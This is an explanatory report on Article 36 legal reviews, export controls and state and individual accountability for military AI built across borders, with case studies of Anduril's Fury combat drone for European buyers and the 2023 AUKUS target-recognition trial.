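# Weapons reviews and accountability when military AI is co-developed across borders

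## Who must review a weapon, and who else decides how it may be used

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks such as recognising targets, steering drones, sorting intelligence and planning strikes. Much of it now comes from cross-border programmes. For example, a firm in one country trains a model, a manufacturer in another builds it into an aircraft, and a third country's air force flies the aircraft while engineers abroad keep updating the model. Weapons law places duties on each state separately, and no treaty names a single authority to review a jointly built weapon for every country that will use it.

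Several kinds of officials share the existing control over a weapon. Government lawyers review it, engineers test it, licensing offices decide whether it and its technical data may leave the country, and commanders set the conditions for its use. All of them work under national rules, which differ even between close allies. If the weapon causes unlawful harm, another body of law determines which states are responsible, and separate rules apply to individual commanders and to firms.

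### What Article 36 requires

The central rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflict that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states are parties, including most NATO members but not the United States. Under Article 36, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a legal review, or an Article 36 review. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts Article 36 among the few rules of international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict) that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

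The four triggers apply at different stages. Study is the early phase, when a ministry explores whether an idea could work, and development is the building and testing that follows. Acquisition covers purchases, including finished products from abroad. Adoption is the decision to take something into service, so it can also cover a commercial drone that an army converts for attack. In a joint programme, one country may reach the development stage years before another signs a purchase contract. Each country must do its own review, even if it is buying from one that has already done so.

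The drafters did not define "weapon", "means" or "method", and how these words are interpreted matters a good deal for AI. Buchan follows a reading in which a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, meaning acts of violence against an adversary. Means of warfare are equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's capacity to attack. A method is the general way a force uses either, such as sending out armed drones in swarms.

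An AI component, meaning a trained model or the software built around one, rarely injures anyone by itself, so it is usually reviewed as part of a larger system. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that a reviewer must consider a targeting sensor when it is a critical component of a missile system, and the same reasoning would cover a target-recognition model. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from spotting an incoming rocket to firing at it. A 1979 US Army regulation was narrower and counted only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. Decision-support systems, which are software that only advises a human being, are harder to classify, and *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) calls their position under Article 36 unclear.

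Each state chooses its own reviewers. Some have standing committees, while others convene a group as needed or give the task to a single official in the defence ministry. Buchan accepts that even a commander in the field, with a legal adviser, could conduct a review, but doubts that this would work for a complex AI system, since a commander may have no access to the engineers who understand it. Reviewers must understand the training process and test results well enough to judge what they mean in law, though they need not be computer scientists. If a private firm built the weapon, they may need to question its staff.

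The reviewer applies other international law as well as the Protocol. Humanitarian law bans particular weapons outright, along with any weapon that causes unnecessary suffering or that no one can direct at a specific military target. It also requires forces to distinguish civilians from military targets and to avoid disproportionate harm. Article 36 also includes any other rule of international law "applicable to the High Contracting Party", meaning a state that has joined the treaty. Reinhold and colleagues report that some commentators count human rights law among these rules, and that the UN Human Rights Committee has mentioned legal reviews of new weapons as one way to protect the right to life.

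Those words about the contracting party also prevent partners from pooling the duty. The United Kingdom has joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the United States has not, so a British reviewer must reject a cluster weapon that an American colleague may approve. Partners can share test data and even legal reasoning, but each must apply its own obligations.

A reviewer can find that a weapon is lawful in its normal and expected use, or that any use would be unlawful, in which case the state may not field it. The reviewer can also clear the weapon with restrictions, which is probably the most important option for AI. Buchan's examples are limiting the system to defensive use, limiting it to stable and predictable surroundings, and requiring direct human control whenever it is operating.

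Such limits exist because a reviewer of an AI system works with large gaps in the evidence. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network produces a given output, so success in trials at telling soldiers from civilians may be, in Buchan's words, "more luck than judgement". Training data may be incomplete or biased, and the system may then behave unpredictably in places unlike those in the data. If it keeps learning after delivery, it can drift from the version the reviewer saw. An enemy can also interfere, for instance by changing how a school bus looks so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle. Buchan argues that the technical experts must satisfy the reviewer on these points, and if they fail, the reviewer may have to impose strict conditions or refuse approval. In a joint programme, those experts may work for a foreign company, under another country's secrecy and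 export rules.

### How many states do this, and whether the others must

States usually keep their reviews secret, so they are hard to count. The standard figure, that "fewer than 20" countries have publicly known review procedures, comes from a 2019 article by Patrick Griffiths for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and Buchan still relied on it in 2026. The true number could be higher, because the figure is old and counts only procedures that have been disclosed. Australia, for example, published a detailed guide to its procedure in April 2024. Even if the figure doubled, most parties to the Protocol would have no publicly known procedure for the reviews they have all agreed to conduct.

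This low count matters to a second dispute, over whether Article 36 binds states that never joined the treaty. Customary international law arises when states follow a practice widely and consistently in the belief that the law requires it, and it can bind states outside the treaty. According to Reinhold and colleagues, the prevailing view is that Article 36 is not custom. The argument that it is custom relies on the number of parties to the treaty, since international courts have sometimes accepted very wide participation as evidence of custom. It also relies on history, since an early version of the duty appeared in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868.

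Buchan finds two difficulties with that case. First, most parties apparently do not carry out reviews, so there is little state practice to support it. Second, when nearly every state is already bound by treaty, their conduct reveals little about whether they would consider themselves bound without it, a problem known as the Baxter paradox. The conduct of states outside the treaty therefore carries special weight, and only two of them, the United States and Israel, are known to review their weapons.

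The practice of the United States and Israel does little to support the argument that Article 36 reflects customary law. The US Department of Defense requires reviews as a matter of policy, and the United States told a UN expert group that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". In a 2016 statement, Israel called legal reviews "the best instrument" for keeping its weapons lawful but said that Article 36 does not bind it. The American review is also narrower than the one Article 36 requires. It covers weapons and weapon systems but not means and methods of warfare more generally, so even after the United States completes a review, an ally may still have to examine matters that the American lawyers were not instructed to consider.

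Non-parties may also have a duty to review weapons under Common Article 1, which is identical in all four Geneva Conventions and commits states "to respect and to ensure respect" for them. The United States and Israel are parties to all four. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the Conventions, argued in 2019 that the duty to review new weapons also follows from this article. Buchan partly agrees, because a state can hardly ensure that its forces obey the law if it never checks the weapons it issues to them. This duty would be narrower than the one in Article 36. It would arise before a state fields a weapon, rather than when it first studies one, and would cover only humanitarian law. The argument looks stronger than the one from customary law because it rests on treaties that bind all the states concerned, but the United States still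 describes its reviews only as policy.

### The extra American approval for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons need Pentagon approval separate from the legal review. Garamone (2023) reported for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that all American weapons go through testing and review, and that Directive 3000.09 adds a review by senior officials. The directive, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials must approve a system within the directive's scope before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, which the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, generally do not need this approval.

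The senior review does not cover early research, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense, and the department can waive the review for urgent military need. Article 36, by contrast, applies from the study stage and has no exception for urgency. Breaking Defense's sources thought the 2023 revision, which added a flowchart and a working group, imposed no major new limits on developers.

The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that this phrase has no agreed definition, and it does not require an operator to be in constant control. The 2023 text also does not require a human operator in the loop, although a Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributed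 to the directive the position that one "has always been in the loop". The directive is therefore a better guide than the press statement for allied lawyers who want to know what an American system can do.

The directive is also changing. It was first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the 2023 version took effect on 25 January of that year. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In the last week of that period, a Washington Examiner commentary, *Trump's AI mandate*, still treated the new text as forthcoming. The 2023 version was therefore the public one at the start of September 2026, though a successor may since have replaced it.

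A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hasty revision. Gallego (2026) was concerned for allies as well as American troops, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the new version shortened testing or limited human judgment. He also asked what protects civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether the Pentagon has briefed allies on the autonomous weapons it is fielding. Allies have no vote on the directive, and a government that bought an American system partly because of the 2023 safeguards would need to find out which version applied to it.

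### Testing, export licences and orders

Test and evaluation means the trials and analysis that show whether a system performs as required under stated conditions. The results give the legal reviewer facts, but they are not a legal finding. Suppose engineers report that a model mistakes 2 per cent of civilian lorries for military ones in clear daylight. Whether a commander may attack based on its output depends on what else the crew can check, how many civilians are nearby and how important the target is. The trial conditions matter as much as the score, because results from dry farmland are weak evidence of how the model will perform in a snow-covered town.

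Partners may also test against different requirements. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares the American wording on human judgment with the British "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases overlap, and a sensible design might satisfy all of them, but none specifies how many seconds an operator needs to cancel an attack. Each government has to turn its phrase into a testable requirement, and two governments can do that differently.

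An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods, software or technical data abroad. The licensing office looks at who will receive the item and what they may do with it. States that have joined the Arms Trade Treaty must refuse to export conventional arms covered by the treaty if they find an overriding risk that the recipient would use them for serious violations of humanitarian law. For a joint programme, the American rules are often the most important. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control US military items and related technical data. This control continues after delivery, so a foreign recipient needs American permission before passing the item to anyone else. A US-controlled part stays under ITAR even after a foreign manufacturer builds it into its own aircraft.

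US export controls under ITAR can conflict with the legal review. An allied reviewer may want a target-recognition model's training records, the list of conditions under which it failed, or its weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour). If ITAR controls that material, its owner needs authorisation to share it. The licensing office decides on grounds of security and foreign policy, and has no obligation to give the foreign reviewer access.

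Rules of engagement are orders that tell a force when, where and how it may use force. They cannot permit what the law forbids, but they are often stricter than the law for political or tactical reasons. In a coalition, a state can also limit what its own forces may do, which is called a national caveat. One air force might let its crews attack on the basis of a machine identification and a radar track, while its partner, flying the same aircraft with the same software, requires a person to see the target on camera. Restrictions from a legal review usually reach the crew through such orders, so a restriction that is left out of them may protect nobody.

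### Who answers after unlawful harm

A state is responsible when its armed forces breach international law, whoever built their equipment, but a tragic error is not always a breach. Humanitarian law requires attackers to take feasible precautions and to judge reasonably on the information they have. A crew that does so and still hits civilians may have broken no rule, even if the software was at fault. This seriously limits accountability in AI cases, because the rules about helpers and joint wrongdoers apply only once someone has shown that a state committed a wrongful act.

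The extent to which Common Article 1 binds states that assist others is disputed. Buchan describes a duty that covers actors whose conduct is attributable to the state and people on its territory or under its jurisdiction. The ICRC holds that states must also use their influence to prevent violations by other states, which would include withholding weapons from a force likely to misuse them. The United States has rejected that wider reading. If the ICRC is right, a partner state that supplies AI components must consider how its customers fight.

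A state can also be responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act. This rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has accepted Article 16 as customary law. The helping state is responsible for its help if it knew the circumstances of the act and if the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. The second condition matters when partners have joined different treaties. For example, a state outside the cluster munitions convention does not become responsible under Article 16 merely for helping a member to break it.

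Most of the argument about Article 16 concerns what the helper must know. Under the commission's commentary, the helper must give its aid with a view to facilitating the wrongful act. That sounds closer to intention than knowledge, and states and scholars disagree about how much it adds. On any reading, a general awareness that weapons can be misused is not enough. However, a software supplier is in a harder position than a supplier of shells because it often stays involved after delivery. If it receives reports of unlawful strikes and keeps tuning the model for the same missions, pleading ignorance becomes much harder.

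Article 47 of the same articles applies when several states are responsible for the same act, for example because they ran an operation through a joint headquarters. An injured state may invoke the responsibility of each, but it cannot recover more than its loss. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let Nauru proceed against Australia alone over phosphate mining under an administration that Australia had shared with Britain and New Zealand. However, the court will not hear a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of an absent state that has not consented. Claims against a state that assisted a breach are therefore difficult in practice, because the court normally has to establish the main wrongdoer's breach first.

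Under criminal law, an individual commander can be guilty of a war crime for ordering an unlawful attack, or for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about. This law is hard to apply when nobody chose the particular target. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, so the swarm searches for them one by one. If the swarm then attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

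Firms mostly face claims for damages in national courts, under the ordinary law of negligence or defective products. Countries differ on what a victim must prove and whether their courts will hear a foreign claimant. In the United States, a military manufacturer often has a special defence. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, the firm is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the firm warned the government of dangers that the firm knew about and the government did not.

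### One model, four states

A hypothetical case shows how these rules work together. A firm in state A writes the code for a target-recognition model. A second firm, in state B, trains the model on images of military vehicles and produces the weights. A manufacturer in state C builds the model into an armed drone, and state D buys the drone and uses it in a war. States B, C and D are parties to Additional Protocol I, but state A, like the United States, is not.

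| State | Duties it has | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| A: writes the code | Decide on an export licence if the code is controlled; follow its own review policy | Whether custom or Common Article 1 obliges it to review weapons; whether code with no weapon around it needs a review |
| B: trains the model | Decide on a licence for the weights if they are controlled; carry out an Article 36 review of any weapon that the state itself studies or develops | Whether a private firm's work on one component counts as development by the state |
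| C: integrates the model | Decide on a licence for the finished drone; carry out an Article 36 review if it develops or adopts the drone for its own forces | Whether it owes a review when every drone is for export |
| D: buys and uses the drone | Carry out its own Article 36 review; issue lawful rules of engagement; obey humanitarian law in each attack | How far it may rely on C's test results; which software updates require a new review |

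A gap in review is most likely in B. Reinhold and colleagues report an argument that a state must review military technology when it sponsors the private firm investigating that technology. If B gave no money and placed no order, the argument does not apply, and the only official in B who looks at the model may be the one who issues the export licence.

Suppose D's drone destroys an ambulance at night because the model classed it as an army lorry. D's reviewer had cleared the drone for daylight only, and D's commander ignored the limit. D is the obvious state to hold responsible, and the commander may face a criminal inquiry. A, B and C probably bear no responsibility for aid or assistance, because none of them knew of any unlawful attack when it contributed. C's position would change if D had already reported a series of such strikes and C's government had kept approving updates for night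 missions. If officers from C had been choosing targets alongside D's in a joint headquarters, a claimant could argue that both states were responsible for the same act under Article 47.

Before the war, D's reviewer might also have asked for the training images to find out how many showed vehicles at night, and A might have refused to license their release because they contained A's controlled data. D would still have a duty to review the drone, and its reviewer would have to restrict the drone to conditions that D could test for itself, or reject it.

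## An American combat drone for European air forces: what allied reviewers need to see

Fury is an uncrewed jet that the American firm Anduril built to fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. No European air force operates it yet, but a German manufacturer has partnered with Anduril to develop a European version, and the Dutch government has joined the US programme that Fury belongs to. Any European state that bought the aircraft would need evidence about its software to complete a legal review, and American companies and officials hold most of that evidence.

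### What Fury does and where it stands

The US Air Force is buying Fury as one of its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), drones that accompany crewed fighters into combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* describes aircraft that will fly themselves and carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with few instructions from the pilots flying alongside them. The prototype, the YFQ-44A, made its first test flight in October 2025. Losey (2025) reported in *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests* that Anduril stressed the aircraft flew semi-autonomously.

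On 17 June 2026 the Air Force announced production contracts for Anduril and its rival General Atomics, which are to build at least 150 aircraft between them by the end of the decade. Anduril's Fury prototype was designated the YFQ-44A, and the production version is the FQ-44A. Ryan (2026), in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*, reported that the first one from Anduril's Ohio factory had left the production line by the end of July. By September Fury had flown with F-35s, but Newdick (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*, wrote that Anduril was still working towards a true demonstration of the two as a team.

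The "mission autonomy" software matters most to a legal reviewer. In the Lieber Institute's *Diverging Standards in the Legal Review of LAWS* (2025), on lethal autonomous weapon systems, the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan writes that the software plans routes, classifies threats, ranks targets and can propose an attack. He gives two accounts of what the human does next. In one, the aircraft attacks unless a supervising pilot vetoes the attack within a set interval. In the other, it cannot attack until a person authorises it.

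Khachatryan calls both arrangements "human-on-the-loop", but under the Pentagon's definitions Fury is an autonomous weapon if the pilot can only veto an attack, and probably a semi-autonomous one if the pilot must authorise it first. The Air Force calls its CCAs semi-autonomous but has not said publicly what the pilot must approve. A European reviewer would have to establish which arrangement applies before almost anything else, and would also need to know whether an update could switch the aircraft to the other, as Khachatryan warns.

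Since he wrote, the Air Force has begun buying the aircraft and the autonomy software separately. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six approved software vendors, three of which (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing to become the main supplier by summer 2027. A government-owned technical standard allows any vendor's software to run on different aircraft. A Fury may therefore fly with software that Anduril did not write, and test results for one combination of aircraft and software would be weak evidence about another.

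### The German and Dutch routes

Anduril and the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall announced their partnership in June 2025. In a statement published by EDR Magazine as *Anduril Industries and Rheinmetall Partner to Design and Manufacture Barracuda, Fury* (2025), they promised European variants of Fury and of Anduril's low-cost Barracuda missile. FlightGlobal reported that Europeans would keep control of production and maintenance. Janes added that a European Fury could suit each customer's command systems and operational constraints.

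In March 2026 Rheinmetall agreed to offer Germany another aircraft, the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed in Australia. Neither TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Gains Major European Foothold As Rheinmetall Joins Forces* (2026) nor Barton (2026), in *Rheinmetall and Boeing partner MQ-28 Ghost Bat for Germany*, listed Fury among the MQ-28's competitors. The Fury arrangement continued alongside the new one, according to Grosswald's *Rheinmetall and Boeing Partner on MQ-28 Ghost Bat for Bundeswehr*. In October Germany abandoned its plan to buy the MQ-28 quickly. Newdick (2026), in *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan*, expects a wider competition that could run into the next decade. That may give Fury another chance, but for now the European version is still a plan and has no known customer.

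The Dutch have gone further, though they have not bought an aircraft either. They signed a letter of intent with the United States in October 2025. Gijs Tuinman, then state secretary for defence, spoke of "total access" to the CCA programme, according to Breaking Defense's *Netherlands joins US for drone wingmen development* (2025). The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Defence joins US initiative on unmanned air systems* (2025) more cautiously called the letter a first step. One attraction was the Dutch F-35 fleet. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the ministry argued that CCAs could work with those jets and the European alternatives could not.

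In April 2026 Tuinman's successor, Boswijk, explained the terms in written answers published in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The ministry had expected to join by buying two test aircraft. Washington asked instead for a contribution equal to their price, and all the test aircraft remain American property. In return, the ministry and two Dutch research institutes, TNO and NLR, get test data and analyses. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF, Netherlands formalize partnership on Collaborative Combat Aircraft development* nevertheless described a partnership "to acquire prototype" aircraft. The Dutch account is probably more reliable because it directly addresses payment and ownership.

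Members of parliament also asked the questions that a weapons reviewer would ask: whether the data would include simulation results or software data, whether the institutes could store it in the Netherlands, and whether Washington could restrict or withdraw access. Boswijk left all of this to a later Project Arrangement, which the ministry expected to settle in mid-2026. The "total access" therefore depended on terms that the two governments had yet to agree.

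The Netherlands may already be required to conduct a legal review, even though it has not bought the drone. Buchan counts considering a purchase from abroad as study, which is enough to trigger Article 36, although an early review can be fairly light. The Dutch ministry describes its participation as research but also says the results will inform a possible purchase, so on Buchan's reading, Dutch lawyers have good grounds to ask for evidence now.

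### Khachatryan's argument, and how far it holds

Khachatryan starts from the buyer's duty to carry out its own Article 36 review, which binds every NATO member except the United States and Turkey. This review also has practical value because, as Buchan notes, a seller's accuracy claims can turn out to be wrong, and the buyer may combine the weapon with equipment or tactics the seller never considered. British policy is to review even equipment that another country's forces already use.

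Fury can carry missiles that have already passed legal review, such as the American AIM-120. The software that helps decide when and against what to fire them is new, so a reviewer has to judge how well it tells lawful targets from unlawful ones. Khachatryan sees two barriers to this. Anduril guards its model weights and core autonomy code as trade secrets, and ITAR restricts the export of critical software. He concludes that if reviewers cannot examine the algorithm that separates a real threat from a false signal, they cannot satisfy themselves that Fury can be used lawfully. A state that fielded it anyway would risk breaching its duty to review, and a later unlawful strike could be a second breach.

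The first step is sound, but the second is a prediction, since no European state has bought Fury and Khachatryan gives no example of a reviewer who asked for material and was refused. The two barriers also need different remedies. An ITAR licence permits a company to share material but does not oblige it to, so either Washington or Anduril could refuse even if the other agreed.

I also think the move from "reviewers cannot see the algorithm" to "reviewers cannot do their job" is too quick.

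 Article 36 prescribes no method of review, and code is only one kind of evidence among several.

### What a reviewer needs, and what could stand in for the code

| Evidence | What a reviewer can judge from it | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Test data, with individual results and trial conditions | How often the software misidentifies objects, and where | Trials that the buyer designs and attends |
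| Known failure conditions | Which limits to place on use | Very little, since the buyer's own trials may miss a rare failure that the developer has already seen |
| Training-data provenance (where the examples came from and who labelled them) | Whether the data cover the places and civilian objects that the force will meet | A summary by region, season, sensor and type of object |
| Human-override design | Whether a person must approve an attack, how long that person has, and what happens if the data link fails | Demonstrations in a simulator and in flight, with deliberate link failures |
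| Source code | Whether the written rules enforce the limits in every case | Inspection at the supplier's site, or a report from independent engineers |
| Model weights | How the exact model responds to the buyer's own test cases | Running those cases on a sealed copy that the supplier controls |

Code access probably matters less for the trained model than Khachatryan implies. Model weights are a very long list of numbers, and neither a lawyer nor most engineers could tell from reading them when Fury might mistake an airliner for a bomber. Reviewers would learn far more by running the model on well-chosen cases. Source code is more useful for the conventional software around the model, such as a rule that blocks a launch until the pilot consents. An engineer can read that rule and look for an unusual sequence of events that would bypass it, one that a few dozen test flights might never produce.

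A supplier's test report is a weak substitute on its own, because the supplier chose the scenarios and an average score can hide a bad result in one of them. Supervised trials are much better if the buyer picks the scenarios, includes some the developer has not seen, and keeps the raw results. Rheinmetall's MQ-28 offer included something similar. European Security & Defence's *Rheinmetall and Boeing partner on German MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2026) describes a digital environment in Germany where German and Australian engineers would test and validate new software together.

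If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. So 300 flawless trials are compatible with a failure rate of about 1 per cent, and a reviewer would need about 3,000 flawless trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Few air forces could fly that many sorties. The rest would have to run most of the trials in simulation, and their reviewers would need evidence that the simulated sensors behave like the real ones. The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble the war in which the force will use the aircraft.

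However, a reviewer can approve a weapon without certainty by limiting the approval to the conditions the evidence supports. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle armed with a machine gun. It distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed on stable ground, but much less well at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of those conditions. Khachatryan mentions a real case in which American reviewers reportedly restricted a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) to open battlefields until its sensors improved.

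A European state could probably defend approving Fury for a narrow use, such as attacking military aircraft over the sea, without having the source code or the weights. It would still need supervised trials, the failure records and a full account of the override. Approval to attack ground targets near civilians would be much harder to defend on that evidence.

### When an update makes the aircraft "new" again

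Article 36 applies to new weapons, and lawyers disagree about when modified software counts as new. Buchan would require another review only when a change is material, such as modifying software that defends an army's own networks so that it can pursue attackers onto their networks. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not require one. Buchan rejects continuous review throughout a system's life, whereas under Australia's guide the review of autonomous weapons continues while they are in service. British policy requires a further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

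In September 2026 Anduril checked how air-to-ground weapons fit on Fury, which began as an air-to-air design. Newdick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury Has Been Fit Checked With Air-To-Ground Munitions*, took this as a sign of broader strike capability in the production version, and D'Urso (2026), in *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury Expands Its Weapons Options With Air-to-Ground Munitions*, read it similarly. A fit check does not mean the aircraft has dropped a bomb. But a state that had approved Fury for air combat would need a new review before using it against ground targets, where civilians are usually much closer.

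A retrained model is a harder case, because its stated function stays the same while its mistakes change. New training images might improve recognition in snow and make it worse over cities. Replacing one vendor's software with another's raises the same problem on a larger scale. Buchan's test can cover both cases if "material" includes changes in performance as well as purpose. The buyer could rerun a fixed set of its own test cases after every update, and send the update to the lawyers if the results changed by more than an agreed margin.

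### Following one update to a European squadron

Suppose a European air force uses Fury only against military aircraft, and a pilot must authorise every attack. The American developer releases version 8 of the autonomy software, which contains a retrained recognition model and lowers the confidence score required to propose a target from 90 to 80 per cent. The weapons and the pilot's screen stay the same, but pilots will see more proposals, and more of those may be wrong.

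Article 36 binds states and does not require a foreign company to tell the European ministry what changed, so the purchase contract has to create that duty. The ministry's programme office must then pass the details to its test engineers, its legal reviewer and the squadron. A note that mentions only "improved target recognition" would not be enough, because it leaves out the lower threshold.

The update also needs American export authorisation, since ITAR would almost certainly cover it. If the US government sold the aircraft through its Foreign Military Sales programme, which the Dutch used to get access to data, the sale agreement could cover the update. If Anduril sold the aircraft directly, it would need State Department authorisation for the new version. Permission to export the software may not cover the training records and test results that the reviewer wants, and the buyer may need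 further consent to pass them to a national laboratory. The licence exemption for Australia and Britain under AUKUS, their defence pact with the United States, would not help a buyer in continental Europe.

The developer and the US Air Force will have tested version 8, but perhaps only with American settings. The European test centre therefore runs versions 7 and 8 on the same cases with its own settings. Suppose it finds that correct identifications rise from 92 to 96 per cent, while false proposals involving civil aircraft double from 1 to 2 in every 1,000 encounters. The increase in false proposals is a material change, even though the overall score has improved. The reviewer might approve version 8 only for airspace closed to civil traffic.

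The ministry can refuse to install the update, and so can its airworthiness authority if national rules give it that power. But refusal is only practical if the contract allows the air force to keep version 7 and still receive security fixes for it. Otherwise the air force must choose between flying software that nobody has cleared and grounding the fleet.

A routine navigation fix would need far less legal work. Suppose version 8 only corrected a position error that occurs when an enemy jams satellite signals. The developer would still have to notify the buyer and check whether its existing export authorisation covers the change, which is more likely for a small correction. Most of the testing would concern flight safety. General Atomics' rival drone crashed in April 2026, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that its test flights resumed about six weeks later with a software fix.

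Buchan does not consider AI a means of warfare if it is used only for navigation. Engineers should still check what else uses the position estimate. If Fury relies on it to calculate a target's coordinates or to stay out of a prohibited area, the estimate can affect where weapons land, and the legal reviewer needs to see the results.

### Would the proposed remedies work?

Khachatryan suggests that American export licences could include annexes listing the code and other technical material that allied reviewers may see. This would need no new treaty and would deal with access before delivery, while the buyer still has some bargaining power. The annex would also have to cover later versions and let the buyer's test laboratories see the material. The purchase contract would need a matching clause, because a licence cannot make the company disclose anything.

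It is unclear who could grant that contractual access. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), Boswijk told parliament that the CCA software belongs to the US government, not the companies. The U.S. Air Force, however, describes a government-owned architecture for which it buys software licences from vendors. A government can own the standard that software must follow without owning the software. If the Air Force holds only a licence, it may have no right to show the code to a Dutch reviewer, and the Dutch would have to negotiate with each vendor.

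Khachatryan also proposes shared tools that could read the autonomy settings on each country's fleet. They could confirm that an aircraft carries the approved version and that nobody has switched off the requirement for human consent, which would be valuable after every update. They could not measure how often the model confuses civil and military aircraft, so they would complement the test evidence but could not replace the disclosure of design information, although Khachatryan hopes they might.

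National settings that disable functions are the most practical of these ideas, and they fit the companies' promise to adapt a European Fury to each customer. A country could switch off attacks that proceed without a pilot's approval, or block all attacks on ground targets. The settings have to stay in place after software updates and when the data link is lost, and the supplier should not be able to change them remotely without the buyer's consent. Each combination of settings also needs testing, and ten independent on-off settings give 1,024 combinations, so countries would do better to agree on a few. Even then, a pilot who must approve each attack may be relying on the same mistaken classification that led the system to propose it.

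The Dutch government has mentioned a more ambitious option, which is to develop its own software. In a companion set of *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), a member of parliament asked what would happen if the American AI did not meet Dutch or European standards. Boswijk replied that the open architecture leaves the Netherlands free to develop its own with Dutch and European institutes and firms. Dutch reviewers could then question the engineers directly and inspect everything they wrote. But the Netherlands would have to pay for the training and testing, and would need American permission and technical data to run the software on an American aircraft. As the software's developer as well as its user, it would also have to begin its legal review with the first design studies.

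## AUKUS: AI models exchanged between three militaries

Australia, Britain and the United States already exchange the kind of material the Dutch are still negotiating over. In a trial in April 2023, their engineers trained target-recognition models together, changed them while drones were in flight and ran them on aircraft from different countries. The three governments have since removed most of the export licences that slowed such work between their firms. They have not merged their legal reviews or testing, so one country's approval of a model does not count as a review in the other two.

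### What Pillar II is

AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021. Pillar I is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technology. According to an explainer from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Pillar II began with cyber capabilities, AI, quantum technologies and undersea systems. In April 2022 the partners added hypersonic weapons, electronic warfare, innovation and information sharing.

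The governments coordinate this work mainly through working groups. Nicastro (2024), in *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*, counted at least eight for the US Congress and warned that secrecy may limit what the public can learn about their work. National budgets fund the work. In 2023, for example, the Pentagon requested $5 million for a cloud-based AI hub where the partners could transfer data and run shared simulations.

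### The 2023 trial

The trial took place at Upavon, on Salisbury Plain in southern England, with more than 70 military staff, officials and contractors. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), listed two types of drone, the British Blue Bear Ghost and the Australian team's CT220. The ground vehicles, which probably served mainly as targets, were a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, a Viking uncrewed vehicle, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90, a troop carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. American laboratories took part, and the British and American governments both described American AI "assets" in the swarm, but the list includes no American vehicle.

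The drones had to work as a group to find and follow military vehicles in real time. The US Department of War classed this as an intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance mission in *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*. The announced task therefore involved recognising targets but not attacking them.

A recognition model learns from labelled examples, and retraining adjusts its weights using new ones. "Live retraining of models in flight" meant doing this during a sortie, so a drone could land with a different model from the one it had at take-off. The Independent reported that the aim was to improve performance against known targets and to recognise new ones that emerged during the mission. Hugh Jeffrey, a senior Australian defence official, said he had watched the teams update models "at the tactical edge", military jargon for close to the action. Neither government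 explained whether the models were retrained on the drones or at a ground station that then sent up the new version. This would matter to a legal reviewer, because retraining at a ground station gives someone a chance to test the new version before a drone uses it.

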